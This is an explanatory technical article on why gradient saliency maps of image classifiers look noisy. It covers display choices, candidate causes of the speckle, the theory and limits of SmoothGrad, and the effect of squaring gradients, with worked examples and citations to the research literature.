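# Squaring, smoothing, guiding and integrating gradients to clean up saliency maps

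## What is a gradient saliency map, and why does it look noisy?

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image or each word of a text matters to a neural network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to every input value, which ordinary deep-learning software computes in one backward pass through the network. A gradient map requires no extra training or changes to the model, but it tends to look noisy. Bright specks cover both the object and the background, so even someone who knows that a photograph shows a gazelle may have trouble finding it in the map. Researchers have proposed cleaning up these maps by squaring the gradient, averaging it over noisy copies of the input, altering the rules of the backward pass, or averaging it along a path from a blank image to the real one. Whether a cleaner map is also more accurate depends on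 what the gradient measures and where the noise comes from.

### The score and its gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most saliency maps explain the score of a single class before the softmax. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient saliency map for large image classifiers. The paper gives the reason for using the score when describing a related experiment, a search for the image that a network scores highest for a class. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the other scores fell, so anything based on the probability mixes evidence for dogs with evidence against the other classes.

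A classifier gives class $c$ a score $S_c(x)$ at input $x$. The raw gradient of this score is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, one for every input value. A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, so the list has 150,528 entries. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed.

The idea is older than its use on photographs. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation for any classifier that has one. The sign of an entry gives the direction of the effect and its size gives the strength. Their probability gradient relates to the score gradient by

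$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

which makes the mixing of classes explicit: the sum brings in the gradient of every other score.

Their largest test used chemical compounds rather than images. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth probabilistic model, to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations. Then they ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to be toxic ranked near the top, and five known to counteract toxicity had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. So raw gradients can be easy to interpret, but here the model was smooth and each feature meant something to a chemist. A photograph has a thousand times as many features, none of which means much alone,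 and the networks that classify photographs are not smooth.

For such networks Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient by a first-order Taylor expansion: close to the image $x_0$, the score behaves like a linear model whose weights are the gradient at $x_0$. The pixels with the largest weights are the ones that need to change least to move the score most, and one might expect them to lie on the object. To some extent they do. Using the maps together with colour segmentation, the team entered the object-localisation contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and got 46.4% top-5 error. The winner, whose training did include object locations, got 29.9%. A speckled map therefore still holds a fair amount of information about where things are. (The maps in the paper are averages over ten crops and reflections of each image, so even these early examples had undergone a little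 smoothing.)

### Sensitivity and contribution

A feature can have a large derivative and still contribute little to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10) everywhere, so an extra dollar in the second investment returns nearly ten times as much as one in the first.

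If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first and 10,000 from the second (the paper misprints the last figure as 1,000). The first investment now ranks above the second. A feature's weight is its sensitivity, or how much the total would change if the input changed further. The weight times the input is its contribution, or how much of the present total the feature accounts for, counting from zero. A third investment with a weight of 20 and no money in it would have the highest sensitivity of the three but no contribution.

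Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values to measure each pixel's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, points out that if black is encoded as 0, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly, because the gradient at every pixel of the ball is multiplied by zero. The paper also notes that the product looks sharper than the gradient alone, but that some of this sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

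A raw gradient map shows sensitivity. Some of the disappointment with such maps may come from reading them as contributions.

### Backpropagation through a ReLU

A linear model has the same gradient for every input, but a deep network's gradient changes from input to input because of the nonlinear units between its layers. The standard nonlinear unit in image networks of the 2010s was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

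Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the score and working back towards the input, multiplying at each layer by that layer's derivative. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative. On the way back, then, each unit is a gate that the forward pass has already opened or shut. Take three units whose forward inputs were 2, −1 and 0.5, and let the signals −0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 arrive from the layer above. What continues downwards is −0.3, 0 and 0.4. The negative signal gets through, since only the sign of the forward input counts. (Guided backpropagation changes this rule and blocks the −0.3 too.)

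As long as no gate flips, the network is a linear function and its gradient is constant. When a gate flips, the gradient jumps. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see it:

$$S(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At the point (0.52, 0.54), only the first unit is open. The score is 0.12 and the gradient is (2, 2), so the two features matter equally. At the nearby point (0.55, 0.53), both units are open. The score rises only slightly, to 0.14, but the gradient changes to (1, 3), so the second feature now matters three times as much as the first. A deep image network has many thousands of these units.

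### From a gradient to a picture

The gradient is a list of positive and negative numbers, three per pixel. A heatmap needs one brightness value per pixel, and every step of the conversion involves a choice that affects how noisy the heatmap looks.

A saliency map can keep the gradient's sign or discard it by taking absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues kept the sign for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and took absolute values for ImageNet photographs, where they found the resulting maps clearer. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient always means that more white at that pixel would favour the class. In photographs the sign depends on context, which they offered as a possible explanation for their ImageNet result. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, so the gradient is positive. For a dark ball on a bright background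 the gradient is negative, although the ball is equally relevant in both images.

Taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, so Ancona and colleagues left the absolute-value map out of their comparison of methods. Their results suggest that this loss may be small on large networks. On Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, the gradient-based methods they tested, all of which keep the sign and multiply by the input, were poor at predicting whether a pixel pushed the score up or down.

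The gradients for the three colour channels are then combined into one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among red, green and blue. Other options are to add the three values, with or without their signs, or to add their squares. Suppose one pixel has channel gradients (0.6, −0.5, 0.1) and another has (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The maximum makes the first pixel brighter, at 0.6 against 0.4, while the sum of absolute values makes them equal at 1.2. With signs included, the sum is 0.2 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the first is much dimmer. The sum of squares makes the first brighter again, at 0.62 against 0.48. None of these rules is wrong, but maps made with different rules can't be compared pixel by pixel.

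Then the numbers have to fit the range of a screen. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and if the largest value sets the top of the brightness scale, the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which means that everything above that level gets the same maximum brightness. The effect is larger than one might guess. Imagine a map of 10,000 pixels in which 20 outliers have a gradient magnitude of 20, 500 pixels on the object have 1, and the remaining 9,480 have 0.1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, dividing by the largest value that remains after the cap gives:

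| Pixels | Gradient magnitude | No cap | Cap at 99th percentile | Cap at 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 outliers | 20 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 500 on the object | 1 | 13 | 255 | 255 |
| 9,480 elsewhere | 0.1 | 1 | 26 | 255 |

The same gradient can produce very different maps depending on where its values are capped for display. Without a cap, a viewer sees twenty white dots on black and would call the map noise. With a cap at the 99th percentile, the object appears bright against a dark grey background. With a cap at the 90th, the whole map is white.

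Rescaling each map separately also makes weak gradients look as strong as any others, even when they have no pattern. If small changes to an image's pixels barely change the score, its map is still as bright as the map of an image where such changes have a large effect.

### Candidate explanations for the noise

Saliency maps look speckled because the gradient itself varies sharply between neighbouring pixels. Display choices can exaggerate or hide the speckle, but they do not create it. There are at least four proposed explanations for this variation. They are compatible with one another but have quite different implications for cleaning a map.

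Smilkov and colleagues raise the possibility that nothing is wrong with the map, and that pixels that look randomly scattered to a person may be central to the network's decision. In a narrow sense this must be right, since the gradient by definition describes exactly how the score responds to infinitesimal changes. Adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer, exploit the few pixels with unusually high gradients. The stronger claim is that the specks also matter for changes of ordinary size, so that without them the network would lack the evidence for its answer, "gazelle". A derivative at one point isn't enough to establish this. If it is true, every method that removes the specks also removes information about the model.

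The map may instead look noisy because the derivative fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. Smilkov and colleagues favour this conjecture and support it with a plot of one pixel's derivatives, which vary widely between two images that no person could tell apart. Ordinary training does not encourage smooth derivatives, and in a ReLU network they are not even continuous. If so, the derivative at exactly this image is somewhat accidental, and an average over nearby images would be more meaningful.

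Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found an extreme form of such fluctuation in untrained networks. Their networks took a single number as input and had 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They plotted the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring points have similar values, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

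Their theorem explains the difference by counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output along which every unit is open, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The more open paths two inputs share, the more similar their gradients are. Suppose that half the units in each layer are open for each input and a quarter are open for both. Then each layer halves the share of common paths, and after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 at ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which each block adds its input to its output. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, it falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a residual network of 100 layers, the model predicts a correlation of 0.7 if the network shrinks each block's addition tenfold, and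 0.1 if it does not.

It is unclear how far this carries over to saliency maps. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why very deep networks are hard to train. Their analysis applies to networks with random initial weights, and they expect the shattering to lessen during training. The theorem also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas the speckle in a map is variation between neighbouring pixels at a single input. A gradient could change completely from one image to the next and still look smooth each time. Shattering therefore makes it more plausible that the gradient at one image is a poor guide to how the network behaves on nearby images, but it doesn't explain why the map looks speckled.

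Saturation is a third possible explanation. A feature can matter a great deal to the score yet have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off. Suppose a score equals $x_1 + x_2$ up to a ceiling of 1. At (1, 1) both derivatives are zero, yet setting both features to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Baehrens and colleagues described an early version of the problem with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, the middle one belonging to a different class from its neighbours. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position determines the class. Second derivatives recover the relevant axis in that case, but they are also zero if the probability is completely flat.

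Saturation alone would produce a blank map, but rescaling could then make it speckled. If the pixels on the object have lost most of their gradient, rescaling stretches the small gradients elsewhere to fill the brightness range. Path methods such as integrated gradients address saturation by collecting gradients from points where the score has not yet levelled off.

The last candidate is the architecture. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window and drop the others. Simonyan and colleagues give the backward rule, which sends the whole signal to the position that held the largest value. With separate two-by-two windows, three positions in four receive nothing from that layer, and a tiny difference in value may decide which one receives the signal. Simonyan and colleagues do not connect this rule with noise, but it could leave a broken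 pattern that reflects the layout of the layers more than the content of the picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related hypothesis from Kim and colleagues, that the problem lies in the ReLUs. On this account, irrelevant features often produce a positive input to some ReLU, which then passes a gradient back to them as it would to any other feature. If either account is correct, it makes sense to change the network or its backward pass, because averaging the finished map would leave the cause in place.

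### Faithfulness and visual clarity

A cleaned map can be judged on its faithfulness and its visual clarity. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map reflects what the model uses rather than what a person expects it to use. Visual clarity is how sharp, sparse and coherent the map looks to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines faithfulness in much the same way and credits Jacovi and Goldberg with separating it from plausibility, the agreement of an explanation with human expectations. Clarity also differs from plausibility, because a crisp outline around the wrong object is clear but implausible.

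A map can be clear without being faithful to the network. An edge detector, for example, produces a sharp picture of the photograph without using the network at all. Real saliency methods can come close to this. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation produced similar-looking maps after random numbers had replaced the network's learned weights.

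A saliency map can be faithful to the model and still look noisy. Suppose a linear classifier has learned weights that vary irregularly from pixel to pixel. Its gradient is exactly those weights, so the map looks like static even though it records the model's sensitivities without error. Any smoothing would make the map easier to read but less accurate.

In practice people tend to judge saliency maps by eye, and Ancona and colleagues warn that this favours methods whose output matches the viewer's expectations over methods that reflect the network more closely. They give an example with a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients produced a tidy map that stressed the empty space in the middle of the digit, which is a sensible feature to highlight in a zero. Changing one pixel at a time and recording the change in the score produced a more scattered map. They then deleted pixels in the order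 given by each map. For roughly the first twenty deletions, following the scattered map affected the score more, but after that following the tidy map did. They interpret this to mean that the scattered map shows the effect of each pixel on its own while the tidy one shows the effect of pixels acting together, so which map is more faithful depends on which effect one wants to know about.

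## What does averaging over noisy copies of the input do?

If the raw gradient changes erratically between images that look identical, one remedy is to average it over many such images. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, does this in three steps and leaves the network as it is:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value of every copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each value.
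2. Compute the raw gradient of the class score at each noisy copy.
3. Average the $n$ gradients, keeping their signs.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{SG}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The average has one signed number per input value, just like the raw gradient, and becomes a heatmap in the same way.

The user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$. Smilkov and colleagues tried several noise levels on photographs of gazelles and judged that 10–20% of the input range best balanced sharpness against the structure of the image, although the ideal level varied between images. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes 50 backward passes, while a raw gradient takes one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still used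 10% noise and 50 copies to clean up heatmaps of the regions in training images that influence a prediction.

### The original evidence

The plot of one pixel's derivatives mentioned in the previous section motivated SmoothGrad. To make it, Smilkov and colleagues drew a single sample of very faint noise (standard deviation 0.01) and gradually added it to the image. At each step they recorded the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient, to make sure any fluctuation was large enough to matter. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly.

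The large swings in the experiment are a good reason to average, at least for that pixel, but they don't show how widely to average. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad's recommended noise is ten to twenty times stronger than the noise in the experiment, so the method averages over much larger changes than the ones that motivated it.

The evidence that the maps improve was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the raw gradient or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, and SmoothGrad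 appeared to separate the objects best.

The paper calls the quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem and says the sharpening may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. It does not include a removal test, which would have measured the effect of deleting the highlighted pixels.

### The gradient of a blurred score

With enough copies, SmoothGrad computes something quite definite. Define a new score as the average of the old one over the noise:

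$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[S_c(x+\epsilon)].$$

Shifting $x$ slightly shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes:

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla S_c(x+\epsilon)].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, which is the exact gradient of the original score blurred by a Gaussian. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) likewise note that SmoothGrad is the gradient of the model's output averaged over noisy inputs. The corners of a ReLU network don't affect this result because random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

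SmoothGrad blurs the score as a function of the image. It does not blur the image itself or mix neighbouring pixels of the map. It can only remove speckle that varies from one noisy copy to another. The linear classifier whose map looks like static has the same gradient at every copy, so SmoothGrad leaves its map unchanged.

A single ReLU shows the effect of the blur. At $x=-0.1$ the unit is shut and its raw gradient is 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the unit opens whenever the noise exceeds 0.1, which is half a standard deviation. This happens with probability 0.31. The gradient is 1 at those copies and 0 at the others, so the average is about 0.31. In general the smoothed gradient of a ReLU is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it depends heavily on the noise:

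| Noise $\sigma$ | Smoothed gradient at $x=-0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.46 |

All of these numbers are correct, because each is the slope of a different blurred function. In this example, a run with 50 copies at $\sigma=0.2$ would also have a sampling error of about ±0.07, and halving that error would take four times as many copies.

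The two-unit network from the previous section shows how blurring removes jumps in the gradient. Its raw gradient is (2, 2) at the point (0.52, 0.54) and (1, 3) at (0.55, 0.53). With noise of 0.1 on each input, the smoothed gradients are about (0.88, 1.77) and (0.87, 1.98). The two points now have similar explanations, and at both the second feature matters about twice as much as the first. But the smoothed value for the first feature is lower than either raw value, because the first unit is shut at some of the noisy copies, even though it is open at both original points.

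### The Taylor-series objection

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and then average. The odd-order terms cancel, since positive and negative noise are equally likely. Written compactly, with $\Delta$ for the sum of the second derivatives over all inputs, the result is

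$$\mathrm{SG}_c(x) \approx \nabla S_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta\nabla S_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Delta^2\nabla S_c(x) + \dots$$

The first term is the raw gradient and the rest are higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues look for a term that represents smoothing, find none, and conclude that SmoothGrad works in some other way. They conjecture that higher derivatives are related to sensible explanations.

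The algebra is fine for smooth functions, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The series is the Taylor expansion of the blurred gradient, so the smoothing lies in the whole sum and there is no reason to expect a separate term for it. Take a score with one input whose gradient is $1+\sin(50x)$, a steady slope of 1 with a fast ripple on top. With $\sigma=0.1$, the series multiplies the ripple by

$$1 - 12.5 + 78.1 - 325.5 + \dots = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004.$$

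The ripple vanishes and the steady slope remains. If the gradient were $1+\sin(x)$ instead, the factor would be 0.995 and the slow wave would survive almost intact. Removing fast variation and keeping slow variation is what smoothing means. None of the individual terms looks like smoothing, and cutting the series off early gives nonsense: after two terms the ripple appears to be 11.5 times as large as before, with its sign reversed. (Seo and colleagues are right in the literal sense that adding noise to the input leaves the network's own gradient as jagged as ever.)

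Taylor series also work poorly for ReLU networks. Such a network is linear between its corners, so every derivative of the score beyond the first is zero there. For the single ReLU at $x=-0.1$, every term of the series is zero, yet the smoothed gradient is 0.31. The difference comes entirely from the corner at zero, which cannot be detected from the derivatives at $-0.1$. Seo and colleagues take the score after the softmax, which adds some curvature, but that curvature does not show where the corners are either.

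They acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and appeal to theorems that networks can approximate smooth functions closely. But a close approximation can still have very different slopes from the original function. For example, $x-\cos(50x)/50$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.02, but its derivative, $1+\sin(50x)$, swings between 0 and 2.

### A straight line through the noisy scores

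Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, avoid Taylor series by using Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions that needs derivatives to exist only almost everywhere. It gives the expected SmoothGrad value for feature $i$ as

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i,\, S_c(a))}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I).$$

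This side of the equation contains no derivative, so one could in principle estimate a SmoothGrad map without backpropagation, by recording how the score varies with each pixel across noisy copies.

The same expression is also the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit, which connects SmoothGrad to LIME. LIME is a widely used method that perturbs an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal and colleagues define a version for continuous features, C-LIME, and prove that its expected output equals SmoothGrad's when both use the same Gaussian noise. So a SmoothGrad map contains the weights of the linear model that best fits the score over the noisy images. For the single ReLU, the line that best fits the noisy outputs has a slope of 0.31.

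C-LIME is simpler than LIME because it weights all samples equally, does not convert features into discrete categories, and has no penalty to keep the explanation sparse. For photographs, LIME usually greys out whole patches instead of adding noise to pixels, so the theorem does not imply that SmoothGrad and LIME maps of a photograph will agree. Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence with small two-layer networks on one simulated dataset and two tabular ones, about bankruptcies and online shopping. The SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations came very close at about 100 perturbations.

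The gradient is more useful for images, which have far more features. In the paper's guarantees, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for C-LIME has an extra factor of the number of features itself, 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image. This makes sense because a backward pass returns a derivative for every pixel, while a forward pass returns only one score.

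Agarwal and colleagues also show that if the raw gradient never exceeds size $G$, moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the expected SmoothGrad map by at most $Gt/(2\sigma)$. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves this bound. The raw gradient of a ReLU network has no such bound because it can jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

An explanation that changes slowly is not necessarily right. A map that is the same for every image never changes at all. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure two properties. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a distance $r$. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation predicts the effect of a change to the input:

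$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\!\left[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(x) - (S(x)-S(x-I))\big)^2\right].$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input. The first term is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and the second is the actual drop. A lower value is better.

They give an example of how smoothing can improve both. A function of two features $a$ and $b$ rises in a staircase pattern, and its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9) its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that $b$ is irrelevant, but raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the value to 18. A wide average of the gradient gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase of 2. For a small change, the raw gradient is more accurate. If $b$ goes from 11.9 to 11.95, the value stays the same, as the raw gradient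 predicts, while the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.025.

How faithful an explanation is depends on the size of the input change it is meant to explain. Yeh and colleagues prove that the raw gradient has the least infidelity for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, so smoothing can improve faithfulness only for larger changes.

The paper's general theorem bounds the infidelity of a smoothed explanation by the average infidelity of the original explanation at nearby points, multiplied by $C_2/(1-2\sqrt{C_1})$. $C_1$ is small when the score's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors at neighbouring points have opposite signs and cancel. With $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.5$, the factor is 0.625. The paper states the condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but the factor is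 positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4, so the bound is useful in fewer cases than stated. Whether a given network meets the condition has to be tested.

In their experiments smoothing lowered infidelity on every dataset, though by very different amounts:

| Images and explanation | Max-sensitivity, raw | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, raw | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
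| MNIST, gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The large gain was on handwritten digits (MNIST). On ImageNet, where noisy maps are the main complaint, sensitivity halved but infidelity barely changed. Each figure is an average over 50 images, and the smoothing used uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel value rather than Gaussian noise. Yeh and colleagues varied the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2. As the radius grew, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so smoothing beyond a certain point makes the map worse.

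### Dependence on the settings

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that explanations should have, contrasts this result with the risk that smoothing drastically reduces faithfulness, citing *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020). *SAM* provides only indirect evidence about faithfulness. Bansal and colleagues studied how attribution maps change with the attribution method's settings, using 1,735 ImageNet images. They compared two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, with robust versions trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image.

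They first varied the number of copies from 50 to 800 with the noise fixed at 0.15. The maps for the standard networks looked stable, but their pixel values changed. In one example, the total difference between the maps at 50 and 800 copies was over five times as large for the standard ResNet as for the robust one. This is compatible with Smilkov and colleagues' finding that the maps change little visibly after 50 copies, but it matters to anyone who uses the pixel values, for instance to rank pixels. Using more copies fixes this, because the average converges.

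Averaging over more copies does not remove the map's dependence on the noise level. In the supplement to *SAM*, maps made with noise of 0.1 or 0.3 differed substantially from maps made with 0.2, again mostly for the standard networks. Bansal and colleagues argue that the noise level is a heuristic choice and ideally should not affect the map. But each noise level defines a different blurred score, and there is no reason why two different functions should have the same gradient. Nothing in the method determines which blurred score the user wants to know about, so a map is incomplete without its noise level.

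A further experiment compared smoothed maps of the standard ResNet with raw gradients of the robust one. The networks are quite different, with ImageNet accuracies of 75.6% for the standard one and 56.3% for the robust one. Yet their maps became more similar as SmoothGrad averaged more copies, with structural similarity rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. In one example it rose from 0.52 for the raw gradient to 0.74 with 800 copies. Bansal and colleagues warn that a user could wrongly infer that the two networks work alike. Some of the rise may occur only because two smooth maps resemble each other more than a smooth map resembles a speckled one. But the rise is also roughly what one would expect if SmoothGrad explains a blurred classifier, because a blurred classifier is itself less sensitive to noise.

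SmoothGrad can also average the maps of other attribution methods instead of raw gradients, but it then keeps those methods' weaknesses. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that if a transformation of the input distorts the underlying method's maps, it also distorts the smoothed maps. One affected method is gradient times input, whose maps depend on which pixel value represents black.

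### What averaging discards

The noisy copies in the "neighbourhood" of an image are all some way from the original. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. Each value moves only a little, but there are 150,528 of them, so the straight-line distance from the image to a copy is about $0.15\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58$. Nearly every copy lies within half a unit of that distance, so the copies form a thin shell around the image. Noise of 0.01, as in the single-pixel experiment, would give a distance of about 4.

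The images on that shell have a kind of grain that few photographs have, and a classifier that never trained on such grain may respond to it oddly. If the score for "gazelle" drops sharply on the noisy copies, the map reflects how the network handles grain more than why it recognised the gazelle. An easy precaution is to report the average score on the copies beside the score on the original. Sarpong and Commey list unnatural perturbations as a common failure mode of attribution methods, and recommend that studies state the perturbation distribution among a map's assumptions.

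Averaging also cancels gradients of opposite sign. For example, a unit might detect edges by computing $|x_1-x_2|$, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. Its raw gradient is (1, −1) if the first pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) if the second is, so the unit is equally sensitive to faint and strong edges. At a strong edge with a difference of 0.6, adding noise with standard deviation 0.2 to each pixel rarely changes which one is brighter, and the smoothed gradient is about (0.97, −0.97). At a faint edge with a difference of 0.05, the same noise reverses the order in nearly half of the copies, so most of the gradients cancel and the smoothed gradient is about (0.14, −0.14).

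The faint edge almost disappears from the map, although the unit responds to it just as strongly. This may be partly why smoothed maps look clean, since the strong edges that remain are also the ones a person sees first. Positive and negative gradients cancel in the average, so a pixel whose influence keeps changing direction looks the same as a pixel with no influence. Squaring the gradients before averaging them, as SmoothGrad-Squared does, prevents this cancellation but discards the sign.

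## What does squaring change, alone and before averaging?

Squaring every value in a finished saliency map mostly changes how the map looks. SmoothGrad-Squared instead squares the gradient at each noisy copy of the input and then averages the squares, which gives a different quantity that can rank pixels very differently.

### Squaring a finished map

Squaring turns attributions of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 into 0.01, 0.25 and 1. Weaker pixels become darker relative to the strongest, so the map looks sparser and cleaner, although it contains no new information about the network.

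Whether squaring helps depends on the outliers. In the first section's imaginary map of 10,000 pixels, with the brightness scale capped at the 99th percentile, squaring lowers the background from 26 to 3 (out of 255) and leaves the object at full brightness. Without a cap, squaring lowers the object from 13 to 1, and only the outliers are visible.

Squares and absolute values put single numbers in the same order, so a test that uses only the ranking gives the same result for both. The ranking of pixels can differ only when a map combines colour channels, as with the two pixels in the first section that tied by the sum of absolute values but not by the sum of squares. The order of squaring and summing also matters. A pixel with gradients (0.6, −0.6, 0) gets 0.72 if the gradients are squared first and 0 if they are summed first. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has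 learned* (2015) defines a pixel's sensitivity as a norm, or overall size, of its three channel derivatives, and notes that any such norm loses the sign.

Squaring can change a signed map a lot, because a strongly negative gradient, such as −3, moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. This may be why Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that squaring alone slightly improved the maps in a removal test. Their formula for the raw gradient keeps the sign, so without squaring, pixels with strongly negative gradients would have ranked last.

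Discarding the sign can also hide a change in the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception V3 with random ones, layer by layer from the top. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. When they took absolute values, the maps remained correlated, and the bird in their example was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. Squaring ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values, so it would hide the change too.

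### What the squares add up to

If only the ranking mattered, there would be no reason to prefer squares to absolute values. But squares have a useful sum. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, describes the squared partial derivative as a common form of sensitivity analysis and gives the identity

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \|\nabla S_c\|^2.$$

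The length of the gradient, $\|\nabla S_c\|$, is the fastest rate at which the score can rise per unit of distance. If the input moves a small distance $\delta$ in the steepest direction, feature $i$ changes by $\delta g_i/\|\nabla S_c\|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that feature. This change raises the score by $g_i$ times as much, or $\delta g_i^2/\|\nabla S_c\|$, so each feature's share of the total rise is proportional to its squared gradient.

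Random noise gives the same shares. If each input value receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, weak enough for the score to stay roughly linear, the score's variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$, and input $i$ contributes $\sigma^2 g_i^2$ of it.

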